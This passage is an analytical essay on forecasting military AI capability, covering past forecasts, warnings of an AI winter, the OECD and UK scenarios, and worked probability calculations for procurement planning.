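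Many of O'Hanlon's "moderate" ratings were right because physics limited how much the technology could improve. Light and radar can't travel far through water, for example, so new sensors were unlikely to make submarines easy to find. His "high" ratings depended more on promising research. He had hoped for lasers that could identify a chemical weapon from a distance, but in 2018 most detectors in service still had to be close to the chemical and tested for one agent at a time. AI forecasters don't have a law of physics that limits how capable a model can become, so they can't predict a plateau with the confidence he had about submarine detection.

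He rated robotics too low because he looked at technologies one at a time and missed what would happen when small, cheap processors went into aircraft. The attacks of September 11, 2001, also gave US forces an urgent reason to use drones. He also failed to foresee how much computers would expose armed forces to cyberattack. He concluded that it is harder to predict what military organisations will do with inventions than what scientists will invent.

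### His forecast for 2040

In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon added ten technologies to his list, one of which was AI and big data. He thought major AI breakthroughs were likely and expected robots to improve dramatically. He described swarms of small robots that share information and attack wherever defences are weakest. He thought armed forces would probably let some robots decide when to fire, because battles would move too fast for people to approve every shot. He said a military revolution might really happen this time, but did not firmly predict one.

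The AI part of this forecast looks accurate so far. O'Hanlon expected computers to combine data from satellites and other sensors automatically, and Maven now does much the same. But he gave no probabilities, and his summary doesn't include a case in which AI stalls or its funding collapses, so a defence ministry can't use the forecast to decide how much to spend on a backup plan.

### Warnings of stagnation since 2018

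Warnings to the Pentagon about stagnation should be graded in the same way. Richbourg (2018), in *'It's Either a Panda or a Gibbon'*, argued that AI was repeating the pattern of its earlier booms. He also wrote that neural networks were extremely useful for matching patterns but had "little application outside of that problem area". That second claim is specific enough to grade, and it was wrong. Neural networks now do days of software engineering and prove famous conjectures. If all of this counted as pattern matching, the claim would rule nothing out.

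Some of his narrower warnings have held up better. The title refers to a network that recognised a panda, then called it a gibbon with 99% confidence after changes to the image that no person would notice. He also pointed out that armed forces often have little training data because armies keep their equipment secret. He thought a third AI winter was avoidable and gave no date for one, so that forecast can't be checked.

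Losito and Anderson (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Looming AI Winter*, predicted an AI winter confined to the Pentagon. They thought the technology was ready but the Pentagon was buying it the way it bought tanks and battleships, with long lists of requirements and too many offices between developers and soldiers. They expected the results to disappoint and the Pentagon to then cut AI funding. They wrote that by 2025 people would hear either more platitudes from officials or real feedback from commanders.

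The predicted cuts didn't happen. The Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2027 was far larger than earlier ones, and commanders used Maven in the war with Iran. But Losito and Anderson were largely right about the obstacles, because senators still complain that the armed forces are slow to buy new technology. Their test was less useful, since platitudes and real feedback can come in the same year. A better test would have named a system, a number of users and a date.

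Carchidi, whose 2025 article described what a burst bubble would do to contractors, had written about a possible AI winter twice before. He published *What if Machine Learning Is Less Than It Seems?* in The National Interest in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought disappointing results in the coming years might lead private investors to withdraw, and he advised the Pentagon to fund some researchers working outside machine learning. He also advised it to ask psychologists, neuroscientists and anthropologists to help design its tests of AI, so that it could tell serious alternatives from exaggerated ones.

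In a 2023 article for The National Interest, *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*, he admitted that his concerns might look unfounded. But he argued that the new chatbots were part of a "race to the ceiling", in which developers were quickly using up what machine learning had to offer. This time he named two alternatives for the Pentagon to support: neurosymbolic AI and causal AI, which tries to represent cause and effect.

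There has been no sign of that ceiling. *AI Scenarios 2030* cites METR figures in which the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Carchidi also made a stronger point in 2023, that the Pentagon was buying flawed systems, such as software for flying combat drones, on the assumption that they would improve. The flaws in many AI systems have since shrunk, but it is still risky to rely on further improvement without estimating how likely it is.

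None of these warnings of a winter has come true, although only Losito and Anderson set a date. The record since 2018 is strong evidence against confident predictions that a winter was close, but very little evidence against a small yearly risk. If there were a 5% chance each year of a winter starting, eight years would still pass without one 66% of the time. If the chance were 30% a year, that would happen only 6% of the time.

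### How likely is a collapse or a plateau?

Few people who write about a funding collapse say how likely it is. In March 2023, an AI governance researcher put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. The estimate was low mainly because people clearly wanted the products, computing was getting cheaper and models showed no sign of levelling off. The researcher joked that the figure was only as robust as a blog post, and disclosed that a collapse would probably put people in AI governance out of work.

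The historical rate of AI winters suggests a higher figure, a 26% chance of one starting between March 2023 and the end of 2030, or 14% if only the second winter counts. The researcher was in effect judging that AI in 2023 was much less likely than usual to enter a winter.

Almost half of that period has now passed without a collapse. If the 5% was right and the risk was spread evenly, a little under 3% remains for the next four years. The historical rate gives 7% to 15% for the same years. Neither figure reflects present conditions. The borrowing, guarantees and long contracts of 2026 make 3% look too low, though revenue protects AI companies better than it did in 2023.

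Estimates for a plateau are even harder to find. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted for the OECD had little confidence that they could predict AI progress to 2030. They agreed that anything from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people was plausible, which gives planners no number to use.

Opinions about technical limits can change quickly. At the end of 2019, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 58% chance that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2025. By March 2023, one researcher thought the chance was no more than a few per cent.

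### The OECD and UK scenarios

Governments have mostly used scenarios instead of probabilities. The OECD paper, which uses information available up to October 2025, has four: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks by 2030. For the other three, the paper estimates time horizons for mid-2030, including how long a car could drive without human help.

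| | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software engineering** | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| **Using a computer to reach a goal** | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month |
| **Controlling a simulated robot arm** | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| **Driving** | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

The scenarios differ far more for software than for driving. If progress continues rather than stalls, the software horizon is 144 times as long, while the driving time is only eight times as long. The choice of scenario therefore matters much more to an army that wants better planning software than to one that wants a self-driving lorry. The paper also sketches a Digital-Only AI variant, in which progress continues on computers but physical abilities lag behind. In that case, headquarters would change enormously and ground robots much less.

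The stall scenario was already out of date for software when the paper appeared in February 2026. METR's figure for that month was 12 hours, three times the level at which progress stops in the scenario.

The best models have also nearly reached the two days that the slow scenario, "Progress Slows", forecasts for mid-2030. These seem to be full days of 24 hours, because two hours doubled eight times is 512 hours, or about 21 full days, which is close to the 24 days forecast for continued progress. The best models had already reached about 40 hours, or a working week, by November 2026, and at their recent pace they would pass 48 hours within about a month. For software, the slow scenario would now require progress to stop almost completely until mid-2030. METR's software results don't test the figures for robots and driving, which could still prove right.

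*AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK government published in June 2026, has five scenarios and also leaves out probabilities. Progress slows after 2028 in two of them:

- **Slow Burn:** developers run short of compute and specialised data, and current model designs reach their limits. A market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups, but the largest technology companies survive and the market has mostly recovered by 2030.
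- **Open Frontier:** a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Cheap models that anyone can download become almost as good as the best private ones, so leading developers lose value and the market falls in 2028.

Even the lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than that of 2026. In Slow Burn, AI is central to military operations in 2030, including drone warfare, but people still supervise most uses.

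The slowdown can't be checked until after 2028, but part of the description of 2030 already looks too cautious. In both slow scenarios, AI is still limited at producing new insights, and the lowest capability score implies it can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own. But OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months after publication. Other parts could still be right, such as AI's weakness at open-ended work and at keeping skills it learns on the job.

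Both exercises help planners imagine different futures, but their labels go out of date quickly. Planners who use these exercises should replace "progress slows" with a measured level of ability and a date, and check every few months whether AI has already passed that level.

### A worked forecast

Scenarios become much more useful once a forecaster adds probabilities. Suppose an army wants to know whether each of two systems will be in service by 2035. One is planning software that uses abilities today's models have. The other is a robot scout that must cross rough country and identify targets without help, which needs abilities that don't yet exist. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

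| | Stall | Slowdown | Continued progress | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of each case** | 10% | 25% | 65% | |
| **Planning software in service** | 50% | 65% | 80% | 73% |
| **Robot scout in service** | 2% | 15% | 50% | 36% |

To get the overall chance, multiply the chance of each case by the system's chance in that case, then add the results:

Planning software: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73

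Robot scout: 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.50 ≈ 0.36

A forecaster who assumed continued progress would have given the planning software 80% and the robot scout 50%. Allowing for a stall or a slowdown lowers those forecasts by 7 and 14 percentage points. The software loses less because it can succeed without better models, although a stall could still hurt it by bankrupting a supplier or making the army less interested in AI. Applying the same allowance to every system would therefore be wrong for most of them. A forecaster should first find out whether today's AI can already do what the system needs.

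The chance of a stall affects the result less than the debate about AI winters might suggest. If the chance of a stall doubles to 20% and the chance of continued progress falls to 55%, the overall chance that the army fields the robot scout drops from 36% to 32%. If instead the army has only a 35% chance of fielding the robot even with continued progress, the overall chance drops to 27%. O'Hanlon's experience and the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI both suggest that the chance of fielding is harder to judge, so it deserves at least as much attention as the chance of a plateau.

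The forecaster can also work out in advance how to respond to bad news. Suppose investment in AI halves in 2028. That makes slower progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the forecaster might change the three chances to 25%, 45% and 30%.

Evidence of a technical stall calls for a different calculation. The forecaster might put the chance that METR's time horizon fails to double during 2027 at 90% in a stall, 40% in a slowdown and 5% if progress continues. If it does fail to double, the forecaster can apply Bayes' rule. Multiplying these figures by the original chances of 10%, 25% and 65% gives 0.09, 0.10 and 0.0325, and dividing each result by their total gives new chances of about 40%, 45% and 15%.

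| | Stall | Slowdown | Continued progress | Planning software | Robot scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original forecast** | 10% | 25% | 65% | 73% | 36% |
| **Investment halves** | 25% | 45% | 30% | 66% | 22% |
| **Time horizon fails to double in 2027** | 40% | 45% | 15% | 61% | 15% |

In this example, one year of poor technical results hurts the robot scout's prospects more than a funding collapse does. The collapse row is probably a bit optimistic, because it accounts for slower progress but not for the damage to suppliers and military budgets. A forecaster who expects such damage should also lower each system's chance within each case.

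### Planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders should prepare for extreme outcomes whether or not they expect them. They point out that events often overturn leaders' plans, as the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each did to an American president. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult results.

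Their main worry is AI that develops quickly and causes a crisis, perhaps after somebody builds AGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of a 2025 exercise that the Canadian research organisation held with the government's Privy Council Office, also urges governments to address the most challenging scenarios immediately. CNAS, the think tank where Wallin works, argued in 2025 that uncertainty about AGI doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions. Carchidi also wanted the Pentagon to prepare for the worst, but to him that meant an AI winter. Advice to prepare for the worst is therefore incomplete until somebody works out which mistake would do more harm.

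If an army expects rapid progress and AI stalls instead, it may have bought vehicles whose software never arrives, or dismissed crews it still needs. That would be expensive, but a technical plateau would hold back its rivals too. If the army expects a plateau and progress continues, a rival could field weapons that the army has no defence against. Since weapons can take 20 years to develop, the army might not catch up before a war. For a plateau, this difference in consequences strongly supports Chorev and Predd's argument.

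It supports them less for a funding collapse, which might not affect both sides equally. If American developers failed while the Chinese state kept its own companies running, an army that had relied on American models would lose money and also be in danger.

Preparation also costs money that then can't be spent on other precautions, although Carchidi wrote in 2022 that "it does not hurt to prepare for the worst". A simple rule is to prepare if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the preparation will be needed and will work, L is the loss it would prevent, and C is its cost.

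To test this on his own advice, suppose the Pentagon spent $110 million on alternatives to machine learning, which is 5% of the $2.2 billion it requested for AI research and development. If there is a 10% chance of a stall, and a 20% chance that the research would then prove useful, p is 2%. The spending is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than $5.5 billion. That seems plausible for a department that wants $46 billion of AI computing in a single year, and the research might be useful even without a stall. The case for spending ten times as much is much weaker.

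The damage an outcome could do is a reason to prepare for it, but doesn't make it more likely. If analysts exaggerate the chance of a disaster to get a minister's attention, the minister can no longer compare it with other dangers. It is better to report the probability and the possible damage separately.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) sets out eight possible worlds instead of a single worst case. They differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or plateaus, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best models. If superintelligence is coming and is hard to copy, an emergency programme like the one that built the atomic bomb might make sense. If AI plateaus, the money is better spent on using existing models and spreading them abroad. Policies such as securing enough chips and electricity, supporting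 basic research and working with allies help in most of the worlds.

None of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions is about money. Adding a fourth, on whether investment collapses, would double the number of worlds to sixteen, probably too many for a ministry to plan for one by one. They also recommend a simpler method, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's foreign affairs observatory. Planners choose the most likely case as a base, then test each policy against more dangerous ones.

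For the robot scout, the base case would be continued progress, and the tests would include a stall, a collapse in funding and a rival that gets a working robot first. The army would do reasonably well in all these cases if it kept developing the robot but retired its crewed scout vehicles only after the robot had passed field trials. If progress continued, the army would spend money keeping some old vehicles longer than necessary, but it would still have scouts if the robot never worked.
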